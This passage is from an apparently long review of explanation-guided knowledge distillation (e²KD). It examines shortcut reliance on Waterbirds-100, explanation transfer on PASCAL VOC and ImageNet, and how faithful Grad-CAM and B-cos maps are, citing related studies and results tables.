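The results probably look better than they should because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose each method's settings by overall accuracy on validation images that included reversed backgrounds. A year earlier, the same researchers had removed such images from the validation set because, as Rao and colleagues explained, the images leak information about the test. Someone who had only the biased images could not tune the method this way.

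All the methods benefited from the leak, but not equally. Plain distillation had two candidate settings, which were two temperatures. e²KD had eight, because the researchers tried each temperature with four values of λ, which controls how strongly the student must match the teacher's focus. Attention transfer and ReviewKD had similar weights to tune, with three and four values respectively, so the comparison with them is fairer. e²KD has little or no lead over them in accuracy.

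The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between runs. Rao and colleagues found that guided ResNet-50s varied by as much as 7 points on landbirds on water, partly because they were trained with different sets of annotated images, while unguided ones varied by less than 1 point. The 5.7-point gain in the shortest ResNet-18 run is therefore uncertain on its own. But all seven comparisons showed gains, most of them near or above 10 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

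### Shortcuts in other distilled models

In Waterbirds-100, the teacher itself tends to rely on backgrounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the student's reliance on them arises in distillation. Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, used teachers without this tendency. They distilled networks trained on ordinary ImageNet images into small students that had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. A digit in the corner of each of the students' training images indicated the kind of bird, but the digits in the test images were random.

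The teachers were hardly affected, with at least 97% accuracy. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 20%.

| Teacher and student | Output matching, no digits | Output matching, digits on all images | SubDistill, no digits | SubDistill, digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 90.8 | 45.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
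| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 96.8 | 66.9 |
| Vision transformer to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 | 24.0 | 96.4 | 58.3 |

A sound teacher evidently does not protect a student that matches only the teacher's outputs if the training images contain a shortcut. SubDistill, which also transfers the relevant parts of the teacher's internal representation, prevented much of the damage, but attention transfer did not. With digits on all images, attention transfer reached 52.0% for the first pair and 29.3% for the second, so its good results on Waterbirds-100 may not carry over to other shortcuts.

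Chormai and colleagues also covered one patch of the image at a time to measure how much each patch mattered to the teacher and to the ResNet-18 students. When all training images had digits on them, SubDistill was the only method they compared this way whose students' patch scores correlated positively with the teacher's. They cite *Good Teachers Explain* as having similar findings but did not test e²KD. They too chose settings on validation images that resembled the test images, which they describe as an "oracle".

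In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri compared teachers trained to rely less on shortcuts with their students, using two image datasets (one a version of Waterbirds) and two text datasets. On average, students trailed their teachers by 5.1 points on ordinary test data and by 7.3 points on data where the shortcuts fail. When the training data contained fewer shortcuts, the gaps shrank to 2.3 and 5.4 points. They tested only distillation that matches outputs, so their results do not cover e²KD.

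They also trained models of the student's size with the same methods but no teacher, and these did about as well where the shortcuts fail, with an average difference of 0.7 points. That suggests guiding the small model directly as an alternative to e²KD. Rao and colleagues needed boxes on only 1% of the images, so this would take little work when someone can still annotate the data. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not compare e²KD with a directly guided ResNet-18.

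Distillation can also change a model's behaviour when no one has planted a shortcut. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared teachers and students class by class, after adjusting for the difference in overall accuracy. With a vision transformer as the teacher, 397 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes shifted significantly at a temperature of 2, and 206 did at a temperature of 5. Chance alone would produce about 50 at the significance threshold used. Overall accuracy also hides these shifts, though they concern classes rather than backgrounds.

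### What "ensures" can mean

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues write in their abstract that e²KD "ensures" that a student learns the right reasons from its teacher, and in their conference slides that it "effectively maintains correct reasoning". Both claims are too strong for the Waterbirds-100 results. By the definition of Ross and colleagues, the teacher is only partly right for the right reasons, because its accuracy drops by 38 points when the backgrounds reverse. A student that copied it perfectly would drop by just as much, so e²KD can at most ensure that the student's reasons are as good as the teacher's. Even after the longest training, the student missed about a quarter of the images that the teacher got right. The results do support the weaker claim that matching explanations makes a student rely more on the bird than matching outputs alone does.

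## Does the student keep the teacher's explanations, and do matching maps show matching reasons?

In the Waterbirds-100 experiments, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inferred a student's reasons from its answers. They also examined the explanation maps to see whether a student keeps the properties that its teacher's maps get from training or architecture.

### Copying a teacher's focus

PASCAL VOC is a dataset of photographs of 20 kinds of object, with a box around each object. One photograph can contain several kinds, so the model decides separately for each kind whether it is present. The researchers distilled two guided B-cos ResNet-50 teachers into B-cos ResNet-18 students. Rao and colleagues had trained each teacher to do well on a different score:

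- **EPG**, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of positive evidence inside the object's box, which the Energy loss rewards.
- **IoU**, or intersection over union, counts every pixel above a threshold (0.05 in this experiment) as part of the map. It divides the area that map and box share by the area that they cover together.

Suppose a box covers 100 pixels. A map with 20 equally strong pixels, all inside the box, has an EPG of 100% but an IoU of only 20%. A map that covers the whole box and 50 pixels outside it with equal strength scores 67% on both. EPG measures how much of the map's strength lies inside the box, while IoU also depends on how much of the box the map covers.

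The table shows both scores in percent, together with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of objects it finds.

| Teacher guided for | Score | Student, no teacher | Plain distillation | e²KD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | EPG | 50.0 | 60.1 | 71.1 | 75.7 |
| EPG | IoU | 29.0 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| EPG | F1 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 72.5 |
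| IoU | EPG | 50.0 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| IoU | IoU | 29.0 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 49.7 |
| IoU | F1 | 58.0 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 72.8 |

With the EPG-guided teacher, e²KD raised the student's EPG by 11 points and closed about 70% of the gap to the teacher that plain distillation had left. IoU fell from 31.6% to 24.8%, towards the teacher's 21.3%, and ended below the score of a student trained without a teacher. So the student also copies its teacher's weaknesses, at least from the viewpoint of a user who wants the map to cover the whole object. The drop in IoU is better evidence of copying than the rise in EPG, because a general improvement in the maps would not have lowered IoU.

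e²KD transferred the IoU-guided teacher's strength about as well as the other teacher's, closing 71% of the remaining gap in IoU, but it closed only 23% of the gap in EPG and 21% of the gap in F1. F1 rose by 2.1 points, compared with 7.5 with the other teacher.

### A transformer taught by a convolutional network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also distilled the B-cos DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, into a small B-cos vision transformer on the full ImageNet data.

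| Transformer's training | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| Plain distillation | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| e²KD | 66.3 | 71.8 |

The gains of 1.5 and 1.7 points are larger than the 0.7 and 1.0 points gained by the same teacher's ResNet-18 student. As with the ResNets, agreement rose about as much as expected from the higher accuracy.

The researchers were more interested in how the maps change when the image shifts. A transformer of this kind cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. If the image shifts diagonally by 8 pixels, the content of every square changes, and the explanation can change a lot even though the picture looks the same. After a shift of 16 pixels, the content of each square has moved intact to the next square along the diagonal. The teacher's convolutions overlap and move in steps of one or two pixels, so its maps are steadier.

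The researchers shifted images by up to 16 pixels and computed the cosine similarity between the explanation maps before and after, over the area both maps covered. With plain distillation, the transformer's maps returned to their original pattern only at a shift of 16 pixels. The teacher's maps and the e²KD student's maps did so every 4 pixels. Nothing in the transformer's design would produce a 4-pixel cycle, so the pattern very probably came from the teacher.

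When a transformer was trained on frozen explanations instead, its maps moved almost perfectly with the image, more consistently than its teacher's. The student cannot have copied this from the teacher. It learned it because training crops the stored map together with the image, so the target moves exactly as the image does. Good behaviour in a student's maps is therefore not in itself a sign of faithful distillation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues predicted this result, and they suggest that similar training could give models desirable properties even outside distillation. The paper reports how steady the maps are under shifts, but not whether the predicted classes also became steadier.

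### The objection that the loss guarantees the result

Since the explanation term rewards similar maps, finding them after training shows that the optimiser worked, and perhaps little more.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues concede that the similarity "might be expected" for this reason. They reply that the student also got better at its task, with F1 rising from 60.1% to 67.6% for the EPG-guided teacher. The loss doesn't include F1, so the added term must have changed more than how the maps look. But better performance doesn't show that the student shares the teacher's reasons. Almost any useful signal from a good teacher could raise F1, and on Waterbirds-100, ReviewKD improved accuracy about as much as e²KD without matching explanations.

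The paper also states that matching explanations should make distillation more faithful, provided the explanations reflect meaningful aspects of a model's "internal reasoning". How well the two explanation methods meet this condition depends on what a match between two maps implies.

### What a match implies for B-cos networks

A B-cos network's score for a class is exactly its explanation multiplied by the image. So if teacher and student had identical explanations for an image, their scores would also be identical. Approximate explanation methods don't guarantee this.

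Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights. Even at a perfect similarity of 1, the student's weights, and therefore its score, can be k times the teacher's, where k is any positive number and can differ from image to image. The explanation term also compares maps for only one class. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph 5 for "dog" and 3 for "wolf", and the student's map for "dog" matches perfectly with k = 0.5. The student's score for "dog" is then 2.5. The explanation term does not constrain the score for "wolf". If that score is 3, the student predicts "wolf", and only the plain distillation term penalises this.

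Real matches are also imperfect, and even when the similarity sounds high, the student's and teacher's scores can be very different. If the teacher's weights have a cosine of 0.4 with the image, and the student's weights have the same length and a cosine of 0.9 with the teacher's, the student's cosine with the image can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76, so its score could be almost double the teacher's or slightly below zero.

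Finally, the weights depend on the image. A match on a photograph of a dog on grass doesn't determine the student's weights for the same dog on a beach. Matches on many varied images make a coincidence less likely, but the training images in Waterbirds-100 always show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

### What a match implies for Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not which features it used there. Two models may both rely on the region around a bird's head, one using the shape of the beak and the other the colour of the feathers. Their maps could be identical, even though a black-and-white photograph would mislead only the model that uses colour.

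Even without matching maps, students inherit properties of this second kind, which a location map would not show. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore them. The teacher gave an image and its recoloured version the same class 92.5% of the time. A student trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities and the true labels reached 82.1%, although its own training images had no altered colours. Students scored considerably lower when their teacher lacked the colour training.

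Researchers also disagree about how accurately Grad-CAM shows the location. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Grad-CAM passed both tests because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by a finer one from guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, since it shows only that the map depends on the model and its training. Failing them may not be decisive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients in modified checks on specially designed tasks.

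Newer tests give mixed results:

- **Areas the network cannot use.** For *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), researchers trained a network that had no access to part of each image. Grad-CAM still highlighted some pixels there. It gives each grid a single weight, so a cell can light up even if the later layers ignore it.
- **A planted shortcut.** In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model learned to rely on a small marker in the corner of the image. It was right on 98% of test images with the marker and 63% without. Grad-CAM's strongest point fell on the marker in every marked image. It also fell on the empty corner in 92% of the unmarked ones, which the textbook attributes to the model's continued reliance on that spot.
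- **Deleting the evidence.** *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a test on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced the model's confidence much faster than deleting random ones. A variant with tighter maps, Grad-CAM++, did worse than Grad-CAM, because its maps left out context that the model used.

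The failure in the first test should not affect the ResNets in the e²KD experiments. Their remaining layers average the cells equally and then take a weighted sum, so no later layer can ignore a particular cell. A different inaccuracy remains, because each of the 49 cells can draw on a large part of the image around it. The hand-sign result also matters for PASCAL VOC, where tight maps score high on EPG, because a tight map can look convincing without accurately showing what the model used. Results for one network may also not apply to another. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the accuracy of such maps varies with the network and its configuration.

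All of these tests used models that hadn't been trained to produce particular maps, whereas e²KD trains the student to do so. Such training can make explanations more accurate. *CAMAL* (2026) uses object outlines to train where a model directs its attention. Removing the pixels with the most attention then lowered the model's confidence faster than with an earlier method. But training can also produce maps that don't reflect the model's computation. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* cites an earlier study that fine-tuned a model specifically to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. e²KD isn't designed to do that, but its loss doesn't distinguish between a student that adopts the teacher's evidence and one that only adjusts its maps.

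### Checks with other explanation methods

One way to tell these cases apart is to compare student and teacher using an explanation method that the loss did not use, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not do this. They also don't report the average similarity of the teacher's and student's maps on test images, and rely instead on example pictures and the scores above. Several other studies offer indirect evidence, but none tested e²KD itself.

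Plain distillation already brings the student's maps closer to the teacher's. Ojha and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet test images and checked whether the teacher's Grad-CAM map was more similar to that of its own student or to that of a student trained without it. The distilled student's map was closer significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance in both pairs of networks they tried, ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 and VGG19 with VGG11. This training did not reward similar maps, so the objection about circularity does not apply. The PASCAL VOC results fit this finding, since plain distillation from the EPG-guided teacher raised EPG by 10.1 points over training without a teacher, and e²KD added another 11.

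Ojha and colleagues also found signs of shared reasons in the models' behaviour. They altered images just enough to fool a ResNet-50 teacher. These images fooled the teacher's students 48% to 52% of the time, and a ResNet-18 trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time. In a test with a different pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated third network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The effect is small, and it disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network.

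Training a student to match the teacher's inner layers seems to bring their explanations even closer. Chormai and colleagues compared the maps of teachers and SubDistill-trained students using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. In patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the SubDistill student's maps correlated better with the teacher's than those of a student that matched only outputs, and the difference grew when the training data was cut from 80% to 25%. The students' order was the same with two other explanation methods, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling. SubDistill's loss compares layer activations, so it doesn't directly reward similar maps. However, the SubDistill student was also more accurate with 25% of the data (89.7% against 83.5%), and higher accuracy alone may bring a student's maps closer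 to those of a good teacher.

The closest parallel to the missing check comes from work on time series, such as heartbeat recordings. *Learning to Reason* (Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami, 2026) proposed Temporal Saliency Distillation, which replaces a short stretch of a series with the same stretch from an example of another class and measures how much the model's probabilities change. The student is trained to match the teacher's pattern of changes. The paper then compared the teacher's and student's explanation maps using four explanation methods on seven datasets. The table shows how much the method reduced the mean squared difference between the maps, relative to plain distillation.

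| Explanation method | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 39% | 74% |
| GradSHAP | 28% | 66% |
| Integrated Gradients | none (7% increase) | 99% |
| Plain gradients | 25% | 66% |

The maps were closer in 27 of the 28 comparisons. Occlusion resembles the training signal, since both alter part of the input and record the effect. The other three methods use gradients, which the loss does not, so their results are more independent evidence. They suggest that a student trained on one kind of explanation can come closer to its teacher in others. But mean squared difference, unlike cosine similarity, also depends on the overall size of the values, so some of the reduction may come from the student's and teacher's scores being more similar in size. The students were also more accurate.

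Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues also tried including only the change in the target class's probability in the loss. The student did worse than when the loss included the changes for every class. This suggests that e²KD may leave out useful information because it uses a map for only one class.

Czufarow and Babin (2026) found some contrary evidence in a small study, *Transferring Visual Explanations*. They trained a ResNet-34 from a ResNet-152 using plain distillation with true labels, then measured how much of the weight in the student's maps fell on the objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. When training relied mostly on the labels, the share rose slightly for Grad-CAM, from 9.2% to 9.5%, but fell from 20.3% to 18.6% for the finer maps of Guided Grad-CAM. The Guided Grad-CAM share fell in all five settings they tried. They conclude that distillation transfers a teacher's broad focus more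 readily than its fine detail.

The evidence for this is weak. Czufarow and Babin compared the maps with outlines of objects, not with the teacher's maps, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful copy. Their fine-grained maps come from Guided Grad-CAM, the method that failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Their baseline, the undistilled ResNet-34, is also unstable, scoring 6.3% for Grad-CAM in one experiment and 9.2% in another with the same accuracy. Distilled students scored about 8% in both, which counts as a 32% improvement in the first and a 10% decline in the second.

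Distillation may also make a student's maps less accurate about what the student itself uses. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, distilled a ResNet-50 into a small MobileNet on 50 ImageNet classes, with five runs per setting. They deleted pixels in order of importance and checked whether the model's performance dropped. Maps from Grad-CAM and three variants did best on this test, and overlapped most with the objects, when the student had trained on labels alone. The study covered only one pair of networks, with an unusually high temperature of 50. If the effect is general, a distilled student's map could resemble its teacher's and still be a poorer guide to what the student uses.
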